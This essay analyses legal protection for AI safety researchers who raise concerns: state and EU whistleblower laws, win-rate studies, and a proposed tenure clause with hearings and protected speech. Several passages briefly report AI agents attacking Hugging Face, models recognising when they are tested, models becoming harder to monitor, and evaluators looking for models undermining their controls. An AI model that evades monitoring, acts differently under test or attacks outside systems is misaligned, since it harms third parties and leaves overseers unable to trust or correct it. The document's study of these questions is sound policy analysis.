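Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni might still have a claim if they had also warned managers or directors about a qualifying danger. They would have to show that the warning contributed to their dismissal, and OpenAI would then have to prove that it would have dismissed them anyway. Balesni discussed his project with board members, but whether he told them of a specific danger or simply asked for their support is not publicly known. The three researchers' letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee came too late to support such a claim.

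Leaving evaluators off the list is defensible. A public authority has legal duties to protect secrets, while anyone can call themselves an evaluator, and a company needs to control who receives details of an unreleased model. But SB 53 itself requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. It seems odd to rely on outside evaluators and not protect the employees who have to explain the models to them.

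A legislature could fix this without protecting disclosures to everyone. It could protect only communication with evaluators the developer has formally engaged, within the scope of that engagement. A company could do something similar by itself, because the EU directive allows an outside organisation to run a company's internal reporting channel. If a developer appointed its evaluator to run that channel, a report to the evaluator would count as an internal report.

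### Disagreeing about strategy

Now suppose Ines tells the chief executive that the company should stop racing its competitors and spend more on safety. She has no particular model or plan in mind. Jacob Coxon gave roughly this kind of warning when he left Anthropic.

None of the whistleblower laws would cover this. The danger may be enormous, but it is hard to call specific because it is spread over many companies and future decisions. A decision to compete also breaks no law. Tenure would protect Ines here because the employer would need an independent cause to dismiss her.

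Sections 1101 and 1102 of California's Labor Code forbid employers to control their employees' political activities, which the state's Supreme Court has interpreted to include supporting a cause. The sections might therefore give some protection to an employee who publicly campaigned for a law to slow AI development, but they are less likely to cover a private argument with the chief executive about the company's budget.

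Legislatures have sensible reasons to exclude disagreements about strategy from whistleblower protection. If every disagreement counted as whistleblowing, a company could hardly replace a head of strategy who opposed its plans, and courts would have to judge business decisions. But the exclusion means a researcher may have to wait until a general worry has become a specific danger before the law protects her for raising it.

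| Law and status in December 2026 | Warning a manager about a lawful but dangerous plan | Talking to METR | Disagreeing about strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force | Protected for safety staff, if the danger meets the catastrophic threshold | Not protected | Not protected |
| New York Labor Law section 740, in force | Protected if the danger is substantial and specific | Not protected | Very unlikely |
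| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | No employee protections | No employee protections | No employee protections |
| EU directive as applied to the AI Act, in force | Protected if the plan may breach the AI Act | Not normally protected | Not protected |
| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, not passed | Would be protected if the company failed to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Would not be protected | Would not be protected |

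### How often whistleblowers win

An employee whose disclosure qualifies can still lose their case. The best-studied example is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the Enron fraud. It protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders, and Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* notes that it may cover some people who work on AI. A researcher at Google or Meta might use it if the company had misled investors about safety.

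*Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007), by the law professor Richard Moberly, examined whistleblower cases from the first three years of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Labor Department investigators, who handled complaints first, ruled for employees in 13 of 361 decisions (3.6%). Employees who appealed to an administrative judge won 6 of 93 cases (6.5%). In 2008 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the department had ruled for whistleblowers in only 17 of 1,273 complaints since 2002.

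These figures make the law look somewhat worse than it was, because some employees settled and may have been satisfied with the result. Some of the losing claims were also presumably weak, since anyone who has just lost a job has a reason to file a claim. But Moberly found that many employees lost because their claims fell outside the law's limits, for example because they had missed a 90-day deadline, worked for a company the law did not cover or reported the wrong kind of misconduct. SB 53 sets similar limits through its definitions of a covered employee and a catastrophic risk. The federal bill would adopt the complaint procedure of an aviation law, which also has a 90-day deadline.

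Congress extended the Sarbanes-Oxley deadline to 180 days in 2010, and the courts have since made it easier to prove retaliation. Trevor Murray wrote research for clients of the bank UBS and had to certify that it reflected his own views. He told his supervisor that traders were pressing him to slant it, and UBS dismissed him in 2012. A jury awarded him about $900,000 in 2017, but an appeals court overturned the verdict because the jury had not had to find that UBS meant to retaliate. In 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously held that he did not have to prove this. The appeals court threw out the verdict again in 2025, over a different part of the jury's instructions, so Murray still had no final judgment in his favour thirteen years after his dismissal.

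Win rates also leave out everyone who never brought a claim. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 people chosen at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, with cases from 1978 to 2020 in 15 industries. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation, between 43% and 57% saw their careers harmed by whistleblowing, and four people received death threats. The percentages are ranges because the facts of some cases were unclear.

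As Beri and Baker acknowledge, the sample contains only famous people whose reports eventually succeeded. Retaliation makes a better news story, so the lists may include too many of its victims. But they would omit an employee whose company quietly forced her out before anyone listened. With only 30 cases, the true rate even among the kind of people on those lists could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 80%.

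The study cannot show whether whistleblower laws reduce retaliation, because it did not compare people with and without legal protection. It does suggest that many whistleblowers first report inside their organisations, as Ines would. Half of the 30 made their first report internally, but more than 80% made their last one to an outsider. A statute that protected only reports to regulators would not have covered the internal reports that half of them made first.

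It is too early to judge SB 53 by its results. Starting in 2027, the state attorney general must publish anonymised information each year about the reports received from covered employees, but the act does not require this to include how many of those employees kept their jobs.

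## A tenure clause for an AI developer, tested premise by premise

Nobody seems to have published a proposal for tenure at an AI developer. Caputo came closest by suggesting removal protections and separate funding for OpenAI's safety teams, but did not list the causes for removal or say who would judge them. The clause below was therefore written for this analysis, and as far as anyone has reported, no developer has considered it.

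| Term | What the clause provides |
|---|---|
| Who qualifies | Employees whose main job is to find, measure or reduce the dangers of the company's own models, and who do not decide whether to release them |
| Probation | Six months, after which protection begins automatically |
| Causes for dismissal | Fraud, including falsified results; harassment; serious and continuing neglect of duty or inability to do the work; deliberate disclosure of secrets on a written list |
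| Never a cause | Telling managers, the board, a regulator or an approved evaluator that a model or plan is dangerous; public criticism that reveals no listed secret; refusing to sign a false statement; being wrong in good faith |
| Hearing | The safety staff elect one panel member, the board appoints another, and the two choose an outsider as chair. The company must bring its charge within 30 days of learning of the breach and prove it. The panel decides within another 30 days, and its decision is binding |
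| Suspension | The company may cut off access at once, but salary and vesting continue until the panel decides |
| Access and computing time | Safety research gets a fixed percentage of the company's computing time, delivered quarterly. A researcher keeps access to every model she has to test, and her share of computing time may not fall faster than her team's unless the panel agrees |
| Outside evaluators | The company lists in writing which evaluators staff may talk to, about what, and who clears documents. Contact that no written rule forbids is not a cause |
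| Closed teams | Comparable safety work elsewhere in the company, or a year's pay and accelerated vesting |

Six months of probation is a compromise between universities, which may take seven years to grant tenure, and Germany, which protects data protection officers from the day they start. If major models come out about every 110 days, a new researcher would work on one or two releases in six months, which should be enough to show whether she is competent. The list of things that are never cause for dismissal would apply from her first day, but during probation she would have to prove that the company dismissed her for one of them.

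To dismiss a researcher after probation, the company would have to show that the misconduct probably happened. Marquette University had to meet a higher standard to dismiss John McAdams, but a developer cannot reasonably keep someone who has probably sent an unreleased model's files to a competitor.

The rules on evaluators meet a request from the three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026. Korbak and colleagues urged the company to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations, so that "no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". Clear rules would also make it easier for an honest company to prove a breach. No list can cover every case, and an investigation like the one into the Hugging Face attack raises new questions every day, so the company would also have to name someone who can answer them quickly.

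The argument for signing such a clause has five premises:

1. Safety staff see dangers first.
2. Fear of dismissal silences them.
3. Job security removes the fear.
4. What they say changes decisions.
5. The costs are smaller than the gain.

### Safety staff see dangers first

Korbak and colleagues wrote that people who work on safety "see risks before anyone else". They have an interest in saying so, but the claim is nearly true by definition for an unreleased model, because hardly anyone else can run it. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the technology behind today's AI, wants safety-minded researchers to quit the leading developers, but he concedes in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026) that those who stay have "vastly more information and resources" than the public.

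The premise is weaker once a model acts on the outside world. Koch and two co-authors point out that OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face only after Hugging Face had announced the breach, and that it kept at least one other incident quiet for weeks, until outside investigators found it. In both cases outsiders told the public first, but they may not have noticed first. If OpenAI kept the second incident quiet, somebody there already knew about it. That person may have been afraid to speak, or may have followed a management decision that nobody thought to challenge.

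Mikita Balesni's career is a better counterexample. According to the three researchers' letter, he was one of the first people to notice that AI models had begun to recognise when they were being tested. He was then working at Apollo Research, an independent organisation, so outsiders with enough skill and access can make some of the same discoveries as insiders.

Employees outside the safety teams may also be the first to see a danger. An engineer might come across a falsified test log, for example. A developer is unlikely to give thousands of engineers a hearing before dismissing them, but it could apply the list of things that are never cause for dismissal to all its employees.

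### Fear of dismissal silences them

Some researchers are probably afraid to speak up, but there are other reasons to keep quiet. Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September 2026, told *Time* that the mood among his colleagues was "almost resignation", in a passage that Bengio quotes. He said they had accepted that the race was happening and thought the best they could do was to "put their head down" and make their own work as safe as possible. This is one former employee's impression after four months at the company. If it is accurate, a better contract would not help much, because people who think objecting is pointless have no reason to object even when it is safe.

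Researchers who own company shares can also be reluctant to speak up, because a warning might lower the shares' value. Paying safety staff in cash rather than shares would reduce that pressure more than a hearing would. Other researchers say nothing because they think the company is handling the risks well.

The thousand or more AI employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* had nothing like tenure. This counts against the premise, though less than it seems. The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI development, and Fortune (2026) called its language careful and slightly vague. Perhaps fear affects what people say more than whether they speak, though any letter that a thousand people can agree on is likely to be vague.

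A developer could have an outside organisation survey its safety staff anonymously, asking whether they had held back a specific objection in the past year and why. If most of those who had said that nobody would have listened, a tenure clause would be the wrong remedy.

### Job security removes the fear

"Removes" is too strong. In surveys, tenured academics are only about ten percentage points less likely than untenured ones to report holding back, and Ceci and colleagues found that professors expect one another to stay cautious until their final promotion. Under the clause, Ines's managers would still decide her promotion and bonus.

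A tenure clause that required a hearing before dismissal would help some people a great deal. A foreign researcher on an H-1B work visa has usually had up to 60 days after losing a job to find a new sponsor or leave the United States. The hearing would normally keep her employed while a panel decided her case, which accelerated vesting would not do.

Staff also have to believe that the company will keep its promise rather than break it and pay a settlement, as some universities have. Researchers would probably wait to see what happened to the first person who used the clause. If the panel reinstated a critic and the company gave her real work again, that might reassure her colleagues more than the wording of the contract would.

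A company that cannot easily dismiss critics has more reason not to hire them. It might prefer timid applicants, or dismiss outspoken hires in their fifth month. A shortage of qualified people limits this to some extent. A venture capitalist writing in Brookings' *Researchers United?* quotes an AI technologist's estimate that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to build a state-of-the-art model, and mentions pay packages of $5 million or more a year. But those figures describe the people who build the most capable models, and a company may find it easier to replace someone who tests them.

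The Brookings essay also suggests that employees can influence hiring and resist recruiting only "true believers". Under the clause, protected staff could take part in interviews without worrying that a bold recruit might cost them their jobs. The company could also publish the number of formal safety objections it receives each year. If a team of 200 raised none during several major releases, that would suggest either that the releases had unusually few safety problems or that the company had hired people who were unlikely to object.

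### What they say changes decisions

The release of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra casts doubt on this premise. According to Koch and co-authors, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said he wanted "to prevent a race into unmonitorability", meaning a race to build models whose reasoning people cannot check. Two days later, OpenAI released Astra, which the company's own white paper described as harder to monitor. Tomek Korbak had studied why this kind of model was becoming harder to monitor.

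Safety staff had studied the problem, the company had published the work, and the chief scientist took it seriously, but OpenAI went ahead with the release anyway. Tenure would have made no obvious difference, because the warning had already reached the people in charge. Staff may have won extra safeguards or an earlier delay that outsiders never heard about, and OpenAI may have had good reasons to think the risk acceptable.

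A company can therefore keep employing its critics but ignore them. The clause could make this harder by giving researchers a right to an answer, as German law does for pollution officers. If Ines filed a written objection to a release, a named executive would have to reply in writing before the release, and both documents would go to the board. The executive could still overrule her, but the directors would see the disagreement in time to ask about it.

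Objections can be worth checking even though many will be wrong. If one in ten is right, checking them all makes sense when a correct objection prevents damage worth more than ten times the cost of a check. By that standard, a week of extra testing could easily be justified for a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, but might not be for a complaint about the model's tone.

False alarms also lead managers to stop reading warnings. The clause protects a researcher who was wrong in good faith, but it would not let her endlessly repeat an objection that her colleagues had already answered. If she did little else, the company could charge her with neglect of duty, and the panel could ask outside scientists whether her concern still had any merit.

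### The costs are smaller than the gain

Acharya, Baghai and Subramanian (2012), in *Wrongful Discharge Laws and Innovation*, published in the *Review of Financial Studies* in 2014, found that one mild kind of job protection makes companies more innovative, contrary to what employers often assume. They argued that after an employee's project succeeds, a company can threaten to fire her unless she accepts a smaller share of the profits. An employee who expects this will work less hard from the start.

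A simplified version of their model shows why the effect is largest for ambitious projects. Let *e* be the employee's effort, which is also the project's probability of success, and let *e*²/2 be the cost of that effort to her. A successful project is worth *V*, of which she expects to keep a share *s*. She maximises *seV* − *e*²/2 by choosing *e* = *sV*. Suppose a law against unfair dismissal raises her share from 50% to 60%. The chance of success then rises from 40% to 48% for an ambitious project worth 0.8, but only from 20% to 24% for a routine project worth 0.4.

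US state courts created exceptions to at-will employment at different times, so the three economists could compare companies in states with an exception to companies in states without one. Their data covered 5,698 listed companies between 1971 and 1999. Thirteen states adopted the "good-faith" exception, which lets employees sue if they are fired in bad faith. Its adoption increased the annual number of patents by 12.2% and citations to those patents by 18.8%. The effect began about two years after adoption and appeared only in industries that innovate a lot. Leaving out California and Massachusetts made little difference to the results.

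The study measured patents, which companies want, and not objections, which they often don't. The good-faith exception was also much weaker than the model clause. It let an employee sue after a dismissal, while the clause makes the company prove its case before one. The economists' own model predicts that very large penalties for wrongful dismissal would make innovation less attractive. So the study is good evidence that a research company can live with some job protection, but it does not show that this clause would pay for itself. (California's version has also become weaker since the data end, because of the *Guz* decision in 2000.)

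The exception for implied promises of good cause resembles the clause more closely. *The Costs of Wrongful-Discharge Laws* (Autor, Donohue and Schwab, 2006) found that this exception reduced state employment rates by 0.8% to 1.7%, whereas the good-faith exception had no robust effect on jobs. A result about whole states may not apply to a few hundred specialists, but it suggests a danger that a developer bound by the clause would hire fewer safety researchers.

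Lawsuits are expensive for employers as well. Acharya and colleagues cite a study of wrongful-discharge trials in California between 1980 and 1986, in which employees won 68% of the time. The average award was $650,000, when the average plaintiff earned about $36,000 a year. A panel that had to decide within 30 days might save a company some of that expense.

The clause's most serious drawback is the risk to secrecy. After dismissing the three researchers, OpenAI said that its work required "a high degree of trust" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). A company cannot let a suspected thief keep using unreleased models until a panel meets, so the clause allows it to cut off access immediately. The outside chair would need the same background checks as staff and would have to make the same promise of secrecy. These measures do not help if the panel reinstates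 someone her managers still distrust. The company would then have to share secrets with her again or, if she agreed to leave, pay her to go, and at-will employment requires neither.

Idle staff are a smaller worry. Very few academics stop publishing after they get tenure, and the clause allows dismissal for serious neglect. It is harder to deal with a diligent researcher whose skills have gone out of date. A fixed term would help. Governors of the Federal Reserve serve staggered 14-year terms, as Caputo notes. That would be far too long in AI, but four years might be reasonable. But a researcher who wanted another term would have good reason to keep quiet in the fourth year.

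A rough calculation shows what the final premise depends on. Suppose the clause costs a developer $8 million a year, mostly for hearings and for the pay of people it would otherwise have dismissed. Suppose also that once every two years, its safety staff see a danger that would cause a disaster if the company went ahead, that the clause raises the chance of a formal objection by ten percentage points, and that one objection in five changes the decision. The clause would then prevent 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.01 disasters a year, or one per century. It is worth its cost if the average disaster would do more than $800 million in damage.

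All of these numbers are guesses, but $800 million is not an absurd figure, since California's SB 53 counts property damage as catastrophic only above $1 billion. If a company expected to pay for a tenth of the damage, the average disaster would have to cost $8 billion before the clause was worth it to the company. The public might therefore gain from a clause that no developer would sign for financial reasons alone.

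### The clause in five situations

Suppose OpenAI's account of the October 2026 dismissals is right, and all three researchers repeatedly broke clear rules on sensitive information. Under the tenure clause, OpenAI could still have taken their badges and cut off their access on the same day. It would then have had to tell each of them in writing what they had done and keep paying them until the panel decided. If they had deliberately disclosed listed secrets, the panel would have upheld the dismissals.

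Jasmine Wang's case shows a gap in the clause. According to Wang, OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. The clause as written covers disclosing a message but not reading one, so an employee who deliberately searched an executive's inbox could not be dismissed for it. The list of causes should include deliberate unauthorised access.

If the researchers' account is right, Korbak and Balesni broke no written rule and Wang opened the email by accident. The panel would then have reinstated all three without having to decide whether OpenAI meant to punish them for speaking out. It could also have reached a different verdict on each researcher, since the allegations concerned different conduct. Whatever the panel decided, OpenAI would have had to charge them over the rumoured board-level memo or leave it out of the case.

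**A deliberate leak to the press.** Ines sends a journalist the technical design of an unreleased model, which is on the list of secrets. The company can dismiss her for this, even if she meant well, but not for sending only her opinion that the model is unsafe. The falsified test log is a harder case because it might be both a listed secret and the best evidence of wrongdoing. The clause would protect her if she took the log to the board or a regulator, but not if she gave it to a journalist. A developer probably wouldn't accept a wider exception.

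**A closed safety team.** The company closes Ines's team and says it will spread the work across other groups. The clause requires it to offer her comparable safety work, or a year's pay and accelerated vesting. It doesn't protect the team, and it does nothing about a reorganisation that keeps everyone employed. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* describes one at OpenAI, which merged its safety and research teams under a single leader while its head of safety systems left. It was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research lead. That may improve cooperation, or it may leave safety staff reporting to someone who wants the next model finished. Addressing that risk would require an independent reporting line.

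**Withdrawn computing time.** If OpenAI had been required to deliver the computing power it promised its Superalignment team in equal quarterly instalments over the four years from July 2023, any shortfall would have been obvious by October 2023, seven months before the team's leaders left. The panel could then have ordered the company to catch up.

A manager could still get around this guarantee. Ines keeps access to every model she has to test, but her manager chooses those models and could give her plenty of computing time on one that nobody plans to release.

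Ines thinks the company should not build its next model and refuses to test it. The clause allows her to refuse to sign a false certificate, but not to refuse testing because she opposes the model. The company could move her to other safety work, and if she refused that too, it could eventually dismiss her for neglect of duty. The clause has this limit because a broad right to refuse could lead to less testing, since the company might release the model without her tests.

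### A union contract

A union contract could give Ines much of the same protection. Such contracts commonly require just cause for dismissal and let an outside arbitrator settle disputes, which is how Sang Hea Kil got her job back at San José State. The contract could cover engineers as well as safety researchers, and the company could not change it alone. A union at an AI developer is plausible, since staff at Google DeepMind in London began a union drive in 2026 over military contracts.

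US labour law would limit what the union could achieve. It requires employers to bargain over pay, hours and working conditions, but generally not over business strategy, so a union could not insist on six weeks of testing. Its protections also exclude supervisors, which might rule out many senior researchers. Employers may permanently replace workers who strike for better terms. Arbitrators usually expect an employee to obey an order first and challenge it later, unless it is illegal or puts her own safety at risk. A "just cause" clause would therefore need the same list of protected speech as the model clause.

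A union would also represent people who disagree with Ines. A Brookings article argues that AI staff have unusual power and could use it to demand works councils or a seat on the board. One of its examples is the staff revolt that helped bring Sam Altman back to OpenAI in 2023. In that case, the staff used their power against the board that was supposed to supervise the company. A union has to represent its members fairly even when they are unpopular, so it could defend Ines's job, but it might be much less willing to support a delay that would reduce the value of everyone's shares.

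### Outside evaluators inside the company

An AI developer cannot dismiss someone employed by another organization. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that staff from Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would begin assessing its models and safeguards from inside the company.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them. The team will examine training, testing and the company's internal use of the models, and Apollo may publicly explain the limits of its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a narrower, six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

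Many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of the employee-level access Altman promised in September, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that it does not meet that promise, but welcomes the choice of evaluators and points out that nobody forced OpenAI to do this.

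Evaluators have an advantage over employees because their salaries and careers do not depend on OpenAI's managers. Apollo's right to explain the limits on its access is also valuable, since the public can find out what its team was not allowed to see. But six weeks is less than half the usual time between major models. OpenAI can also decline to renew a pilot without proving cause, so an organisation that wants to be invited back has some of the same reasons for caution as an employee on a short contract.

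Evaluators also need employees to tell them where to look. Ines knows which test ended after three days, while an evaluator might spend weeks on the wrong logs. If she could lose her job for telling them, the evaluators would learn less, so this remedy and the model clause would work better together than alone.

### Leaving

In his essay of 8 October 2026, published a week after news of the OpenAI dismissals, Bengio argues that safety work at the leading companies is not slowing a dangerous race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He invites researchers to join organisations without shareholders, such as LawZero, the nonprofit he founded in Montreal to build AI that is safe by design. He says that Canada and Germany committed more than $200 million to LawZero's work that month. Bengio has an interest in this advice because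 he is recruiting, but the funding also means that researchers who follow it may have somewhere to go.

Resigning can attract attention that an internal memo never would. After Coxon resigned, dozens of politicians around the world called for new AI safety rules, according to *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* (Thompson, 2026). Coxon did not need tenure to attract this attention. But later resignations may attract less, and people who leave cannot warn anyone about the next model. According to the Brookings essay, others take their places, "often with similar ideas".

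The replacements may also be less worried. Suppose 20 of a developer's 100 safety researchers would object to a dangerous release. If 15 of them follow Bengio's advice and the company replaces them with people who would not object, only 5 objectors are left for a tenure clause to protect.

Bengio could reply that those 20 were not changing anything, and that protecting them would only make it more comfortable to stay at a reckless company. The release of Astra partly supports this reply. If objections from inside almost never change a decision, a worried researcher loses little by leaving and may do more good elsewhere. But the most worried researchers are the ones the company most needs to keep if their objections delay even one dangerous release every few years.
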